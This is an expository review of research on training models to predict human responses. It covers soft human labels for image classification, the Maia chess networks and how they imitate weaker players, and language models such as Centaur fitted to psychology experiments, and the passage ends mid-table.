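- **Class averages** give every bear the average of people's responses to all the bears. A model can learn from them that people confuse bears with dogs, but not which bears.
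- **Distilled labels** are the averaged predictions of three models trained on correct labels. They are soft and differ from image to image, but the differences come from models.
- **Shuffled responses** are real human responses to a different image of the same category, from the same image set and condition and with the same number of responses.

Shuffling within these groups makes the last test much stricter than shuffling across all images. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the answers across all their photographs, accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance for ten categories. That shows only that labels have to fit their pictures. In Hou's version, a picture of a bear still gets responses to a bear under the same distortion, so the model loses only the information specific to that picture.

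This table counts the 18 comparisons (two models, three held-out sets and three seeds) by whether the real human responses gave a clearly better NLL, a clearly worse one, or neither:

| Human responses against | Held-out distortions: better / unclear / worse | ImageNet16H: better / unclear / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 17 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 18 |
| Distilled labels | 18 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 / 14 |
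| Shuffled responses | 18 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 7 / 9 |

The results for held-out distortions are clear evidence that the models learned from people's responses to particular images. Softness alone can't explain the advantage of human labels, because distilled labels are soft too. General knowledge of which categories people confuse can't explain it either, because the class averages and the shuffled responses both contain that information. The shuffled responses also reflect how hard each distortion is, which rules out that explanation too. The tower study lacked this kind of control.

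Hou also tested the already trained models by replacing each image with another of the same category and condition, while still scoring the models against people's responses to the original. The advantage of training on human labels over correct ones shrank or reversed in all 36 comparisons, as expected if the models' predictions depend on what is visible in each image.

### A separate experiment: correct labels win

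The last column of the table comes from ImageNet16H, a separate experiment with the same sixteen categories. It has 1,200 photographs, each at four levels of phase noise, which scrambles an image's spatial structure. The experiment's 145 participants took part online, according to *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026). Hou used 28,997 of their responses and, for the main test, removed every photograph that had also appeared in training or validation.

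| Test | Rule for choosing the epoch | Human labels better | Unclear | Correct labels better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out distortions | Original | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Held-out distortions | Common | 31 | 5 | 0 |
| ImageNet16H | Original | 0 | 9 | 27 |
| ImageNet16H | Common | 0 | 7 | 29 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and Hou chose the best of three for each model. Under the original rule, this was the epoch after which the model best predicted the kind of label it was trained on, either correct labels or human responses, in the validation data. Models trained on human responses therefore had an advantage in both training and the choice of epoch. Under the common rule, the best epoch for every model is the one after which it best predicts human responses. This changed the epoch for 21 of the 36 models trained on correct labels but hardly affected the counts.

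Under the common rule, even a model trained on "correct labels" relies on some human responses to choose the epoch and the temperature, so a developer with no human responses couldn't reproduce these results exactly.

Compared with no fine-tuning, training on human labels clearly improved Qwen's predictions of the new participants in all nine comparisons and Intern-Decision's in six, but made d1's worse in seven. Human labels were not clearly better than correct labels in any comparison.

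### The same mistakes, slightly more often

The models trained on human responses did better on one measure, matching people's mistakes. When a participant in ImageNet16H chose a wrong category, these models rated that category most probable 2.15 to 2.71 percentage points more often than the models trained on correct labels did. The range covers the three held-out sets, averaged over models and seeds, and all three intervals exclude zero. On the held-out distortions themselves, the gains were 5.4 points for blur, 4.5 for noise and 2.0 for sketches, though the gain for sketches is uncertain.

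The score's denominator is all the trials on which the person was wrong, so a model can raise its score just by making more mistakes on those trials. For example, if its error rate on them rises from 50% to 60% and a fifth of its errors still match the person's, its score rises from 10% to 12%.

Splitting the cross-entropy gives a more direct test, and its results on ImageNet16H are weaker. Under the common rule, the part for which error people make was clearly better with human labels in 5 of 36 comparisons and unclear in the other 31. Under the original rule it was better in 16, so some of the apparent benefit under that rule came from the choice of epoch. The 2-point gain does not prove that the models learned people's typical confusions, though none of these results contradicts that explanation.

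The loss comes from the other part, predicting whether the new participants would be right. The models trained on human responses were clearly worse at this in 32 of the 36 comparisons.

### Why the advantage disappeared

One possible reason is that the models had learned to predict too many human errors, like the first model in the bear example. People were right about 63% to 65% of the time on the training images but 78% on ImageNet16H. If that were the only problem, a new temperature could largely fix it. In the bear example, the best temperature would reduce the first model's penalty on the clearer image to about 0.63, just below the second model's 0.64.

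Hou refitted the temperature on a fifth of the ImageNet16H photographs and tested on the rest. The models trained on correct labels still matched people better in all 36 comparisons. Adding an adjustment for each category, to correct any overuse of some answers, improved every model, but those trained on correct labels still did better in 35. The models trained on human responses must therefore have mispredicted which images people would find hard, as well as how many.

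The controls suggest the same. On ImageNet16H, models trained on class averages, which contain no information about individual images, predicted people better than models trained on real human responses in all 18 comparisons. Models trained on responses to other images did at least as well as those trained on the correctly matched ones in most comparisons. What the models had learned about particular images helped them predict people in the first experiment, but in the second it often didn't help or made their predictions worse.

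Models can learn from the human responses in ImageNet16H, so an unsuitable dataset doesn't explain this result. When Hou trained the four models on part of ImageNet16H and tested them on other photographs from the same experiment, human labels gave a clearly lower NLL than correct labels in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the other two were unclear. For one Qwen model, the NLL was 0.904 with human labels and 0.988 with correct ones, at about 81% accuracy for both. In all 12 comparisons, the differences in accuracy and in wrong-choice agreement (on trials where the model and the person were both wrong) were uncertain. The same people contributed to the training and test responses, which may have helped the models trained on human labels.

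Human labels therefore did best when the training and test responses came from the same experiment. But the two experiments differed in their images, participants and procedure, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The type of distortion may not be the main obstacle, because the training data included phase-scrambled images, which probably resemble ImageNet16H's phase noise more closely than blurred images resemble anything else in the training data.

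The difference in procedure may plausibly explain the difference in results. Someone who sees an image for a fifth of a second may miss different things from someone taking part online. The results for OpenCLIP, an image-and-text model that Hou did not fine-tune, fit this idea. On the held-out distortions, it did worse than the models trained on human responses in all 36 comparisons, and blurring its input helped. On ImageNet16H, it did better than those models in 29 comparisons without blurring and worse in all 36 with it. Blurring may capture something about people's vision in the first experiment that doesn't apply in the second, though it may also simply work badly on images with phase noise.

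A better test would be to show new people the ImageNet16H images for 200 milliseconds, followed by the noise pattern. If the models trained on human responses predicted these people's responses better than those of the online participants, the procedure would be at least partly responsible. If not, the photographs or the original participants would be more likely causes.

Even after ten epochs of training instead of three, human labels never had a clear advantage on ImageNet16H, though Qwen and Intern-Decision still did better with them on held-out blurred images.

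The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the tower study, where the benefit of human answers extended to photographs and to different people. That study measured agreement between answers, whereas Hou's main measure is the quality of the probabilities. The models' top answers can come closer to people's while their probabilities become less accurate, as the small gain in matching people's mistakes suggests.

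### When the test labels decide the winner

Changing the test labels can also reverse the result, even when the images stay the same. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) collected new human labels for two sets of digits. The first set has about 3,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset whose original labels record the digit each writer meant to write. The second has about 2,500 ambiguous digits, each made by a neural network that blended two digits, and their original labels came from another network's probabilities.

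The researchers asked 480 people to say "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possible digits, and about six people judged each image. People's most common answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the ambiguous ones.

They then trained small networks on each kind of label. These are the accuracies of one of them, LeNet, on the ambiguous digits:

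| Training labels | Tested on the network's labels | Tested on people's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| The network's labels | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People's majority answer | 61.4% | 65.3% |
| The spread of people's answers | 63.7% | 71.6% |

Training on the network's labels does 24 points better on the first test and 11 points worse on the second. Neither test uses a ground truth, since a blend of a 4 and a 9 has no correct answer apart from how someone or something classifies it. The handwritten digits do have correct answers, and training on the spread of people's answers did slightly better than training on the original labels, both at matching what the writers had meant (85.4% against 84.5%) and at matching what people saw (86.7% against 85.0%).

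Pavlovic and colleagues also point out that collecting several human answers adds information about disagreement and can also replace a bad label with a better one. For ambiguous digits on which everyone agreed, switching from the network's labels to people's majority answer raised LeNet's accuracy by 14.8 points, and using the full spread of answers added only 4.0 more. Where people disagreed, each of these changes added 4.4 points. A study that compares only the original labels with soft labels can therefore mistake the effect of correcting labels for a benefit of learning people's uncertainty.

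The spread of answers mattered more for the probabilities. On handwritten digits people disagreed about, LeNet's divergence from their answers was 2.21 after training on the original labels, 1.66 after training on the majority answer and 0.67 after training on the spread. On digits everyone agreed on, it was about 0.18 with all three. The networks were small and the images simple, and the researchers caution that natural photographs may give different results.

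## Chess: predicting the moves people make

Peterson and colleagues collected 511,400 human answers about photographs. Lichess already hosted over a million games a day in 2020, and its players make 511,400 moves in well under an hour. The site records every move along with the position, the time left and both players' ratings. With this much data, researchers can train a network on human responses from scratch instead of fine-tuning an existing one.

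Chess also has a close stand-in for the ground truth. Chess programs, or engines, play far better than any person, and one of the strongest, Stockfish, can estimate how good each move is. The stand-in isn't perfect, because many positions have several moves of about equal value, so a player who picks a different move from the engine's hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Maia

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and the network then learns to predict the moves the search selected.

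McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used the same type of network but trained it to predict the next move a person made. They trained nine networks, together called Maia, each on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band. The bands ran from 1100 to 1900, and the average rating on the site was 1525. Maia takes the current position and the last six moves by each player as input and predicts the move to which it assigns the highest probability, without searching ahead. Adding even a small search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, perhaps because a search finds consequences that players overlook.

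Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the model predicts the move the player made. Each prediction is compared with one person's move, with no adjustment for matches that occur because the model and the player both found a good move. The test used about 500,000 positions per rating band. It excluded opening moves, which many players memorize, and moves made with under 30 seconds left. Leela, in the table below, is an open-source version of AlphaZero.

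| Models | Move-matching accuracy | Effect of the players' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 15 search depths | 33–41% | Higher for stronger players at every depth |
| Leela, versions of varying strength | Up to 46% | Small |
| Maia, nine networks | 46–52.9% | Highest near the band each network trained on |

People often limit how far ahead an engine searches so that they have a chance of beating it. This didn't make Stockfish more human-like. Its strongest versions were the best at predicting the moves of players of almost every rating, including weak ones. The mistakes a weakened engine makes are mostly different from the ones people make.

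However, Maia and Leela differ in more than their training labels. Leela learned from positions in its own games, many of which people would rarely reach, and it is designed to be used with search. To match the tower experiment, researchers would have to train two copies of one network on the same human positions, one to predict the player's move and the other to predict Stockfish's choice. McIlroy-Young and colleagues didn't do this, so the labels may not account for the whole gap between Maia and Leela.

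### Predicting blunders

All the models were worse at predicting bad moves than good ones. But Maia almost always predicted moves better than Leela did, whatever the quality of the player's move, including blunders, so its advantage doesn't come only from predicting good moves.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained separate networks to predict whether a player was about to blunder, which they defined as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half the test moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best network was right 67.7% of the time from the position alone, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings, the time left and Stockfish's evaluation.

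Another network was given positions that had occurred more than ten times and predicted, for each one, whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered. It was right 76.9% of the time. Pooling many players' moves may have made this task easier by reducing noise. But positions that recur come mostly from openings and endgames, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

The researchers also tried using the move-prediction networks to predict blunders, but the specialized networks did far better.

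### Maia-2 and Maia-3

The nine Maia networks were trained separately, so their predictions can change erratically with rating. One network may predict that players will find the right move, the next may predict a blunder, and the one after that may predict the right move again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network trained on 169 million games, or 9.1 billion positions. This network takes both players' rating categories as input and learns how each should affect its prediction. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in about 27% of test positions, compared with about 1% for the original Maia.

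Maia-3 is the current version. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained it on Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that every skill level had about equal weight. The network represents a rating k as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for very weak play and one for engine-level play:

e(k) = γ·e(weak) + (1 − γ)·e(strong), where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

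A player rated 1500 therefore gets 70% of the weak vector and 30% of the strong one. On 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |

Allie is a 2025 model that processes a game as a sequence of moves. Maia-2 may be better than its score suggests, because it was trained on slower games and is given only the current position. A small version of Maia-3 improved from 54.0% to 55.4% when it was also given the seven previous positions, and it improved most for weaker players.

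People's choices also depend on things that aren't visible on the board, such as earlier moves and the clock. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) started with a model given only the position and the players' ratings. Adding the last 20 moves raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 52.9%, and adding information about the clock raised it to 55.2%. In a tower experiment, the equivalent might be a participant's tiredness or previous answers.

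### Why the gap should narrow for stronger players

Suppose that players of a certain rating face a position in which 45% of them make a tempting mistake and 30% find the best move. An ideal model of those players predicts the mistake and matches 45% of them, while a perfect engine matches 30%. If stronger players face the same position and 70% of them find the best move, both models predict that move and match 70%. In general, the gap between the two models is

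gap = average over positions of (share choosing the most popular move − share choosing the best move)

This is zero in positions where the most popular move is also the best. As players improve, that should happen more often, making human moves and correct moves nearly the same training target.

Tang and colleagues' results fit this. The table uses the most accurate of three versions of each engine for each group of players.

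| Players' rating | Stockfish | Leela | Maia-2 | Maia-2's lead over Leela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.9% | 40.5% | 51.7% | 11.3 points |
| 1600–2000 | 39.8% | 44.5% | 54.2% | 9.7 points |
| Over 2000 | 44.6% | 48.7% | 53.9% | 5.2 points |

Leela's accuracy rises by about 8 points from the weakest group of players to the strongest, while Maia-2's rises by about 2. But Maia-2 puts everyone rated over 2000 in one category, which probably limits its accuracy for the best players. Maia-3 improves on earlier models that don't search by up to 5 points, with the largest gains for very strong play, so the gap between Leela and models trained on human moves may be wider for the strongest players than the table suggests.

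*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tested more directly whether knowing which moves are good helps predict the moves strong players make. Its model, also called Matilda, takes Maia-3's 16 most probable moves and adjusts their probabilities, using Stockfish's evaluations where they are available. The model is still trained to predict the human move. In blitz games by players rated over 3000, the adjustment raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%.

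Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions on the same data, one with the evaluations and one without, to isolate their effect. The evaluations reduced the NLL of moves by 2.3% for players rated 2800–2900, 5.1% for those rated 2900–3000 and 9.6% for those above 3000. They helped most when Maia-3 favored a move with a tactical flaw and the player avoided it. When the player made a mistake, the evaluations made the predictions worse.

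Players who secretly use engines could produce the same pattern. Between 76% and 98% of the moves in Carlson's unfiltered data for ratings over 3000 came from openly automated accounts or accounts that Lichess had flagged. Carlson removed those moves, but some moves by cheats may remain. Results from the board game Go are somewhat reassuring. A Go engine's evaluations hardly helped to predict amateurs' moves, but they reduced the NLL by 1.8% for professionals in 2014–15, before strong Go engines were available to copy.

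Matilda as a whole improved on Maia-3 by less than 1% for players rated 2500 to 2800. Carlson had Stockfish evaluate hardly any of their blitz games, which made up most of the data for those ratings, so the small improvement doesn't show that engine evaluations are useless for predicting these players' moves. The controlled comparison covers only players rated above 2800.

### What happens inside a network that imitates a weaker player

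With the same weights and position, Maia-2 can predict a blunder when its rating input is low and the best move when the input is high. At the low setting, the network might not detect what makes the best move good, or it might detect this and still predict the blunder.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied this in over a million positions where the prediction changed from a blunder to the best move as the rating input rose. They first trained simple classifiers to detect 172 facts about the board, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time on average, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating input. A classifier trained at one rating also worked well at the others.

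The researchers then retrained only the network's output layer, which converts internal activity into moves, to predict the best move. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 facts, using positions in which that fact mattered. At the lowest ratings, the share of new positions in which the network predicted the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the layers only on activity from the highest rating setting, the share at the lowest ratings still reached 80.0%.

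So when Maia-2 imitates a weak player, the network still contains most of the information needed to find the best move. This doesn't show that it first chooses the best move and then suppresses it. In positions selected because a knight is under attack, a retrained output layer can learn to save the knight from information about where the knight is and where it can safely go. The original network may never have combined that information into a preference for the best move. The retrained layers also did badly on positions selected for other features, usually worse than the original layer, so each had learned something fairly narrow.

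Jiao and colleagues conclude only that the rating input changes how the network uses what it has detected, and they don't rule out other mechanisms. Their 172 facts describe the current board, not what will happen several moves later. Tang and colleagues had already found that Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, which is more demanding to compute, was harder to read from Maia-2's internal activity at low rating settings. At those settings, the network may therefore lack some of the information a strong player needs, or represent it more weakly.

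A network can also misjudge a position without having the right answer stored anywhere. In one puzzle in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the player to move can win by sacrificing the queen, but a chess-playing network estimated that player's chance of winning at 12.3% before the sacrifice and 100% after it.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, looked for where in Maia-3 the rating input has its effect. The version Litman studied has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are components that combine information from different squares. Litman removed one head at a time and measured how much the network's score for a given move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

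depth = Σ (layer × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

Litman applied this to knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. Raising the rating input from 700 to 2500 moved the average depth 0.88 layers further into the network, compared with about half a layer for forks by other pieces. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two deeper heads became four to eight times more important for knight forks as the rating rose. The network therefore seems to rely on additional, more specialized computation at high ratings. It doesn't look like the network finds a strong move first and blocks it later.

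But these figures come from positions in which Maia-3 predicted the fork at every rating, so there was no mistake to explain. Litman also measured blunders that the network could have predicted in similar positions. The computation for these blunders also moved deeper, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, even though the blunders became less probable. The measure doesn't depend on whether removing a head raises or lowers a move's score, so it can't show whether the deeper heads lowered the blunder's score.

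Maia-2 may keep so much information at low ratings because the same weights have to predict both players rated over 2000, who notice most threats, and beginners, who often miss them. It may be easier for the network to detect every threat and give it less weight when the rating is low. A beginner who loses a knight may never have seen the attack, so the same mistake can have different causes in the model and the person. The original Maia network for players rated 1100 never learned from stronger players, so repeating Jiao and colleagues' tests on it would help to show whether the extra information in Maia-2 comes from strong players' games.

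### What move-matching misses

Otter's most probable move matched the player's 55% of the time, but the player's move was among Otter's five most probable 91% of the time. Many of its failures therefore occur in positions where people choose among several plausible moves. Monroe and colleagues suspect that weak and intermediate players are too inconsistent for a model to predict much more than 50% of their moves.

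Perplexity takes all of a model's probabilities into account. It equals e raised to the NLL, if the NLL uses natural logarithms. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves. Tang and colleagues reported a perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2 and 4.67 for the best original Maia network. The improvement was largest for players rated over 1600.

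Using only the most probable move also hides blunders. Suppose that 60% of players find a good move and the other 40% divide evenly among four blunders. A model that gives each move exactly these probabilities still predicts the good move every time. Tarun Kumar S reports that Otter predicts too few blunders and attributes this to its training, in which rare moves have little weight. But ideal cross-entropy training would give each blunder in this example its true probability of 10%, so the cause could instead be the use of only the most probable move. Comparing the total probability that Otter gives to blunders with how often players make them would show which explanation is right.

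Individual style is also hard to see in move-matching accuracy. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 top players of the past, including Fischer and Kasparov. It also measured how much the overall mix of board changes produced by a model's moves differed from the player's, with 0 meaning identical.

| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Difference from the player's mix |
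|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Adapted to each player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Adapted, with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

Adding search made the model much worse at predicting individual moves but brought its overall mix of moves closer to the player's. Sogliuzzo and colleagues caution that search may simply spread the model's choices more evenly. Drawing moves at random from the adapted model's probabilities could test this, because it would add variety without search. The remaining difference of 0.101 is still large. It is the same as the difference between the two most similar players, while two sets of games by the same player differed by 0.046 on average.

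Carlson's results suggest that style matters more among weaker players. Giving Matilda a short learned description of each player reduced NLL by 1.39% for players rated 1000–1250, but by only 0.28% for those rated 2250–2500. Strong players have fewer reasonable moves to choose from, so personal habits affect their choices less.

### From billions of moves to thousands of answers

Maia-2 learned from about 900,000 times as many human responses as the tower models did. Most chess positions beyond the opening occur only once, so a chess network usually gets one human response per position, just as the tower models got one per tower. But it trains on so many similar positions that it can learn which mistakes are common at each rating. A model trained on 10,000 towers may learn only people's most obvious tendencies.

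Attempts to model individual players show that tens of thousands of human responses can be too few if the pattern is subtle. Carlson describes earlier work in which fine-tuning Maia on one player's games improved its accuracy for that player by 4 to 5 points, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the original Maia often predicted the player's moves better than the fine-tuned version. At roughly 30 moves per game, 1,000 games is 30,000 human responses, three times as many as in the tower experiment. The tower models may need fewer, because people's shared errors about towers are probably less subtle than one player's differences from others of the same rating.

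Some methods need less data from each player. The model in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) can adapt to a new player from about 20 games by starting with a description of similar players. Carlson's player descriptions begin to help after about 60 moves. Both methods rely on a network already trained on a huge number of other people's games, and a researcher starting a new experiment on towers or photographs won't have such a network.

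Chess also has the advantage of ratings, which Lichess calculates from the results of a player's games, so a network can learn which mistakes are typical of each skill level. By contrast, a participant who judges 100 towers and gets 63 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 54% to 72%, a range too wide to separate most participants by skill.

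## Language models and records of human decisions

A researcher with a new experiment and few participants might do better to start from a model that has already learned from many other experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues described such a model in *Centaur* (2024), which *Nature* published a year later as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They collected the records of 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each participant's session as plain text. They then trained a language model, Centaur, on this dataset, which they called Psych-101.

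### Training only on the choices

In one experiment, participants learn to sort shapes into two categories by pressing R or C. A transcript might record that a participant saw a big black square, pressed C, and then learned that the correct category was R. Centaur receives the whole transcript as input, but its training loss is only the negative log-likelihood of the participant's choices, each predicted from all the text before it. For the black square, training makes "C" more probable, although C was wrong. The correct answer appears only in the feedback, which helps the model predict later choices because participants learn from it. Centaur is therefore an example of human-response fine-tuning in which the correct answers are often in the input but are never the training target.

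Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. As in the tower experiment, they trained only small adapters, which amounted to 0.15% of the model's size.

They first tested Centaur on the tenth of participants they had held out. Its average NLL was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for specialized models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means that Centaur gave the choice the person made a probability of about 0.64 (geometric mean), compared with about 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for the specialized models. Centaur did better than the specialized models in all but one of the experiments where they could be compared.

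They also tried experiments that differed from the training data in various ways:

| Experiment | Difference from the training data | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task | A story about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | Three options with unknown payoffs instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | No logic problems in the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

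The logic result is weaker than it looks. The questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers. If these questions did too, giving each answer equal probability would produce an NLL of 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's. Fine-tuning may have helped on these questions mainly by making the model less confident.

In all these tests, the model predicts each choice from the participant's real earlier choices. A simulated participant has to continue from its own choices instead, so small departures from human behavior can build up. Binz and colleagues ran such simulations for three experiments, including the two-step task, in which people choose a spaceship, land on a planet and look for treasure. Some people repeat a choice that paid off, while others use a better strategy that considers which planet each spaceship usually flies to. *Taming the Centaur(s)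 with LAPITHS* (2026) treats this mix of strategies as the human error profile for the task. Centaur's simulated runs included both strategies and mixtures of the two, as people's do. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a varied class of students, but the simulations covered only three of the 160 experiments, and Musslick (2025) describes Centaur's ability to generate behavior as largely untested.

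None of this work compares training on human answers with training on correct ones. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with a model that had no fine-tuning, so some of Centaur's gain could come from practice with the transcripts' format.

### Could Centaur predict people without using the task?

Suppose a participant chooses between two keys and presses the same key as last time on 80% of trials. A model that predicts from this habit alone, with no information about the task, gets an NLL of 0.50, much better than the 0.69 for guessing.

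Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns like this in people's sequences of choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the idea on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. They altered the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what happened on each trial.
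- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever the rest of the text contained.
- They removed everything except the choices.

With missing or misleading instructions, Centaur still predicted people better than the specialized models on all four tasks, though it beat the original Llama on only two. Given only the choices, it beat the specialized models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. They also found that it did best on every task with the complete transcript, so it must use some of what they removed.

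The first two tests are weak evidence of a shortcut. In one of the tasks, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens. Even without the instructions, the transcript describes each tree, the key the person pressed, the points they got and the points they would have got for planting it. Most readers could work out the task from that. In the test with the order to output J, the transcript goes on to show a participant who doesn't always press J, so a model meant to predict that participant should disregard the order too. A fairer test would give new people the same order and see whether Centaur predicts what they do.

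The choices-only test is more convincing because it includes no description of the task. Still, people do repeat or alternate keys, and a good model of people should predict that. Researchers go wrong when they treat a low NLL as evidence that a model has captured how people solve the task, because a shared habit can lower NLL just as a shared preference for one answer can raise κ.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) praise the dataset but object that Centaur hasn't been severely tested and lacks basic limits of the human mind. Their own tests found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Binz and colleagues had instead used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to help predict how long people took to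 respond, which a model can do without having human limits itself. Their predictions explained 58% of the variation with Centaur, compared with 40% with Llama.

Binz and colleagues did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's criticism before it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* In that article, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute points out that Liu and Ding tested only four tasks, but he thinks they have shifted the burden of proof. The closest thing to a reply from Centaur's developers is a later result on new tasks, described below.

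### What smaller models learn from the same data

Other researchers have examined the shortcut more thoroughly. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 models on Psych-101, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. They divided each transcript into four kinds of information, namely the instructions, the items, the feedback and the person's earlier choices. If the strongest version of the shortcut criticism were right, the earlier choices alone would be enough:

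p(next choice | instructions, items, feedback, earlier choices) = p(next choice | earlier choices)

A weaker version is that a model needs the layout of the transcript to find its place but ignores the content of the items and feedback. To test this, Oh and Gobet replaced that content with generic placeholders in around 30 experiments, keeping the layout and the choices. This removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. Changing the order of trials made no difference in a task with independent trials, but it did in one where earlier responses determined what came next.

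So these models do use the items and the feedback, though 75.7% may overstate how much. A model that had lost the useful information could still guess, and its NLL would be no worse than chance. These models did worse than chance, which means they made confident wrong predictions, perhaps because the placeholders looked unlike anything in their training. Oh and Gobet ran these tests on their own small models, and Centaur might use the transcripts differently, even though it learned from the same data in much the same way.

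They found that model size made little difference for new participants in familiar experiments. Fine-tuning reduced the NLL of a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528. Using a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family lowered it by only another 0.019. With larger adapters, the 0.6-billion-parameter model matched Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

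New experiments gave a different picture. Oh and Gobet concentrated on eight of the models, whose other features were easiest to compare:

| | Familiar experiments, new people | 18 new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Range of NLL across the eight fine-tuned models | 0.509–0.537 | 0.788–1.033 |
| Best model without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Fine-tuned models that beat it, out of all 14 | 14 | 3 |

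On new experiments, most of the models fine-tuned on the ten million human choices in Psych-101 predicted people worse than a larger, 14-billion-parameter model that had never trained on that dataset. A researcher whose experiment resembles those in Psych-101 could reasonably use a small model, but for an unfamiliar experiment the size and quality of the pretrained model matter more.

### How general post-training changes the fit

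Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. Companies usually put this base model through post-training before releasing it, to make it a more useful assistant. Binz and colleagues studied how post-training affects a model's ability to predict human choices. They used Psych-201, which is larger than Psych-101 and includes more participants from different ages and cultures. It has about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants.

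They compared base models from three families with their post-trained versions and expressed the difference in negative log-likelihood as Cohen's d, an average difference divided by a standard deviation. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small.

| Type of post-training | Average loss of fit to people (d) |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Handling images | 0.07 |

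These losses are small, but they are consistent. The base model did better in almost every comparison.

One possible explanation is overconfidence. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A base model that gives A a probability of 0.70 gets an NLL of 0.61. If post-training raises that probability to 0.95, the NLL worsens to 0.93, although the model's most probable answer is still A. Binz and colleagues reasoned that if post-training only made models more deterministic, the models' most probable answers would match people's at least as often as before. They matched less often, so post-training must also change which answer is most probable.

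This means overconfidence can't be the only cause of the loss, but it could still account for much of it. Any difference left after a temperature correction like Hou's would show how much post-training had changed besides confidence.

The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned models in Alibaba's Qwen family, d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models kept getting better at predicting people, so more or better pretraining text seems to help, while current post-training undoes some of the benefit. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's rules of thumb and biases from text, and that training for correct reasoning overwrites them.

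Giving the model details about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis, barely changed the fit (d between −0.02 and 0.02).

However, further training on human choices can improve the fit. On Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data, Centaur predicted people better by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.48. This is good evidence that Centaur did not just memorize its training tasks. It is weaker evidence that Centaur does not rely on a shortcut, such as repeating the last key, because a shortcut like that could also help in new experiments. Repeating Oh and Gobet's placeholder test with Centaur on these tasks would show how much of the gain depends on the tasks' content.

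### Games with a history and games without one

Shapira and colleagues also found that post-training made models match people's decisions less well in some situations, but better in others. They compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. For each human decision, they recorded the probability each model gave to each available option. They correlated these probabilities with what people did, then counted how often the base model or the post-trained model in a pair had the higher correlation.

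| Setting | Human data | Which model predicted people better |
|---|---|---|
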